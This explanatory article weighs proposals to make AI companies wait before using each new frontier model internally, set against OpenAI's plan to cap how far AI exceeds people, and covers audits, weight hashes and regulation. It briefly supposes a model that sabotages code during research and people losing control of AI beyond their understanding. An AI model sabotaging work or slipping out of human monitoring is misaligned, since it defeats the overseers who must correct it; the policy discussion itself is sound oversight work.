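On 2 December, Gould and Bostock published estimates based on the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which projects how AI progress might speed up as AI does more of the research. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days.

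The wait applies to each new frontier model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. But each wait delays a company by less than its full length, because research with the previous model continues. Suppose, hypothetically, that each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait, the company uses the old model to do research that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations, it loses 120 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses just under five days per generation, or 28 days in total, which is a third of Häggström's figure.

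A 60-day wait would set a company back about five days if each new model made research 1.1 times as fast, and 40 days if each made it three times as fast. The rule therefore slows companies most when self-improvement is fastest, much as Amodei's comparison with a control rod suggests.

The old model also limits how much a longer wait can delay the successor. Suppose the new model could finish developing its successor in 30 days and the old one could do it in 45. A 60-day wait then delays the successor by only 15 days, because the old model finishes before the wait ends. A 14-day wait delays it by almost five days. Making the wait 4.3 times as long therefore makes the delay only 3.2 times as long. Something similar may explain why, in Gould and Bostock's estimates, the delay from a 60-day wait is only 3.4 times as long as the delay from a 14-day wait.

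A company could reduce the delay further by saving work that needs little help from AI, such as installing chips, for the days when its best model is unavailable. But the wait has another benefit, even if it hardly slows the company down. If researchers find during the wait that a model sabotages code, they can keep it away from its successor.

### Why not stop altogether?

Amodei considers a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He also says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

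Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is close but not where the edge is, and he thinks the driver has to stop. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow down from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, but after reading the second essay he raised his estimate to 85.

Waiting two months could prevent a disaster if tests during that time would reveal that a model is dangerous. Otherwise, the wait only postpones the disaster. Amodei and Häggström therefore disagree partly about how much safety researchers can learn from a model in the time available.

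They also disagree about what one company owes the world if its rivals continue. Häggström believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, unconditionally, so he objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait without guarantees from competitors. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Stopping would be a much larger sacrifice than a 60-day wait, and its value depends on whether it would persuade rivals or governments to act. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

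In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he opposes a pause only because some developers wouldn't join it. If so, Mowshowitz wants him to say that a pause including everyone would be desirable. If Amodei would oppose even that, Mowshowitz wants him to defend his position without using China as a reason. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would find out if it can't be.

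Competition from China is a weaker argument against a short wait than against a permanent stop. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of an American lead of 6 to 12 months. But they might slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and can also steal models and methods. They would have less to copy if American companies progressed more slowly.

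Theft can also make a wait dangerous. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worries that if a company builds a very powerful system and then delays using it, somebody may steal it. He wants companies to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Under his condition, a company could not resume just because 60 days had passed, but somebody would have to decide when they were ready. Anthropic's delay of pretraining works the same way, and Anthropic makes that decision itself.

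### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a rule would limit how far AI can advance before developers have shown that they can control it, whereas a waiting period affects how fast it improves.

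NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes two principles. The limit should rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test should be whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI argues that people could lose control of an AI too far beyond their understanding, even if its values were perfectly human.

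OpenAI suggests locating the thresholds by combining other evaluations with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own progress.

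Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. A company could therefore keep to a perplexity limit while its AI became much better at research.

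Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They give government no specific role and rely on standards that companies agree on among themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the proposal as an agreement among labs. Amodei wants limits set by law. His fifth principle would let an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't name the thresholds either.

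The wait and the limit could work together. A wait gives researchers time to study a new model, and the limit would give them a reason to keep it out of research after the wait ends. For now, the wait is much closer to a usable rule, because counting days is easier than measuring how far AI exceeds people.

### What the White House accord leaves free

Amodei and Altman made these proposals two months after President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, it also urges companies to admit embedded evaluators and allows the companies to meet and agree on safety standards.

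The signatories called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so each company can still choose its own speed. In Gan's model, that freedom weakens the effect of better audits. The permission to meet may be more useful, because companies that want a shared waiting period can now at least discuss one. Amodei had warned in September that some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

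### Is any length supported by evidence?

Nobody has shown that 14, 60 or 90 days is the best length. Showing that would require knowing how many serious faults each extra day of study reveals, how much harm it prevents, and how much people lose by getting better AI later. Proposals differ widely. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The AI Futures Project has briefly discussed a rule that only AI trained at least nine months earlier may do AI research.

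A 14-day wait is probably too short for the most worrying models, even if it is enough for many simpler checks. According to annawang, more capable models start to have problems that short tests are likely to miss, including problems with long tasks, memory and groups of agents. A fault that appears only after three weeks of continuous work can't show up in a 14-day test.

In September, Amodei wanted an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities. If superintelligence is a reasonable stand-in for those abilities, Gould and Bostock's estimates imply that a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year and a 14-day wait about a tenth. At the 60-day rate, adding a full year would take a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, since the estimated delay per day of waiting is smaller for the longer wait. The wait is only one of Amodei's five principles, but by this measure, with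 a wait of 14 or 60 days, the other four would have to supply most of the extra time.

A wait of 60 to 90 days is therefore easier to defend than one of 14 days. It leaves time for some slower tests, and if Gould and Bostock are roughly right, a common rule of that length would delay American companies by less than their likely lead over China. The choice between 60 and 75 days is a matter of convention. Two or three months would be easy for companies to agree on, though the evidence doesn't rule out four.

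### Can anyone see whether a company waits?

Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't check either of Anthropic's delays. They never saw the original November date, and they won't see when pretraining begins. The company also decides for itself which work counts as safety research and which as capability research. If its new model finds errors in its training code, for example, fixing them might make the next model safer but might also make it more capable.

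Embedded evaluators could check some of this. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and Anthropic has begun working with them. But Mowshowitz says that labs haven't given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect commercial secrets. The evidence about self-improvement is also incomplete. Diario TI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because of help from its own AI. It also reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

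The wait would be easier to check if it began with a public or audited record. Under annawang's proposal, a company sends an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers that training produces), and the wait begins that day. The auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the model in use is the one the company filed. The hash doesn't show whether anybody used the model during the wait, so the auditor would also need access to the company's computer records.

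This proposal also has a clearer exemption. Until the wait was over, a company could use the model internally only for safety testing, so it couldn't evade the limit by calling other work safety research. That would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's version, but it would block harmless uses. annawang would let the auditor approve early use in an emergency, for example when a newly corrected model could stop an older one from doing damage.

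The rule must also specify which models it covers. If a wait applies only to models that are significantly better than the previous one, a company could make many small improvements and never wait. annawang avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. If the threshold were a 10% improvement, two improvements of 5% would compound to 10.25% and trigger the wait.

### One company or every company

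Anthropic can probably keep its 14-day wait even if its competitors don't wait. Under the invented figures above, it would lose less than five days of progress per model, and less still if the improvements between models were smaller. A 60-day wait would lose about four times as much progress. A rival that didn't wait could use that lead to take customers or get further ahead in self-improvement. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

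Anthropic could offer a longer wait without committing itself to fall behind. It could promise to wait 14 days whatever its rivals do, and 60 days once OpenAI and Google agree to wait 60 days too. That would answer part of Häggström's complaint, since Anthropic would keep a minimum and give its rivals a reason to join it. The companies would still need a way to check that the others were waiting.

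A law would remove the need for every company to volunteer. Amodei says self-regulation isn't enough because one company that breaks the rules could endanger the public. But some people suspect the rules would favour the companies that helped to write them, a danger economists call *regulatory capture*. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only the richest labs can afford to follow would let those labs shut out newcomers. He also says Amodei has given too little attention to controlling the regulator, which could become the plan's single point of failure.

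The charge applies more to licensing and costly audits than to the waiting period. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, and the wait would slow whichever of them had just produced a significantly better model. A smaller company that was catching up could usually continue. Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to dismiss, because an agency that can lengthen the wait could use that power badly or under political pressure.

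Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, says Anthropic's private lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes in his essays. Diario TI also cites a draft bill from Anthropic, which became known in October, that would have overridden state AI laws. In his November essay, Amodei instead says that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

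### Who may change the number?

Anthropic can change its 14-day wait at any time. Amodei says it may lengthen the wait over time, but he presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. This freedom is a serious weakness because the company has already dropped its pledge to pause. Under Amodei's proposed law, a qualified agency could lengthen the wait, but Congress would presumably have to change the law to shorten it below the minimum.

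As with the two firms' tests, a change should be based on evidence about harm. Anthropic could record when its researchers found each serious fault, both during the wait and in continued testing after day 14, and let the embedded evaluators check the record. If researchers kept finding serious faults in the third or fourth week, the wait would be too short. If they found none after the first week in model after model, there would be less reason to demand 60 days, provided the later tests were good enough to catch the faults that take longest to appear.

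Faster self-improvement could also justify a longer wait, because each model would then bring a larger change for researchers to study. METR's finding about Anthropic is evidence of this kind, and a regulator could ask to see the parts the company withheld.
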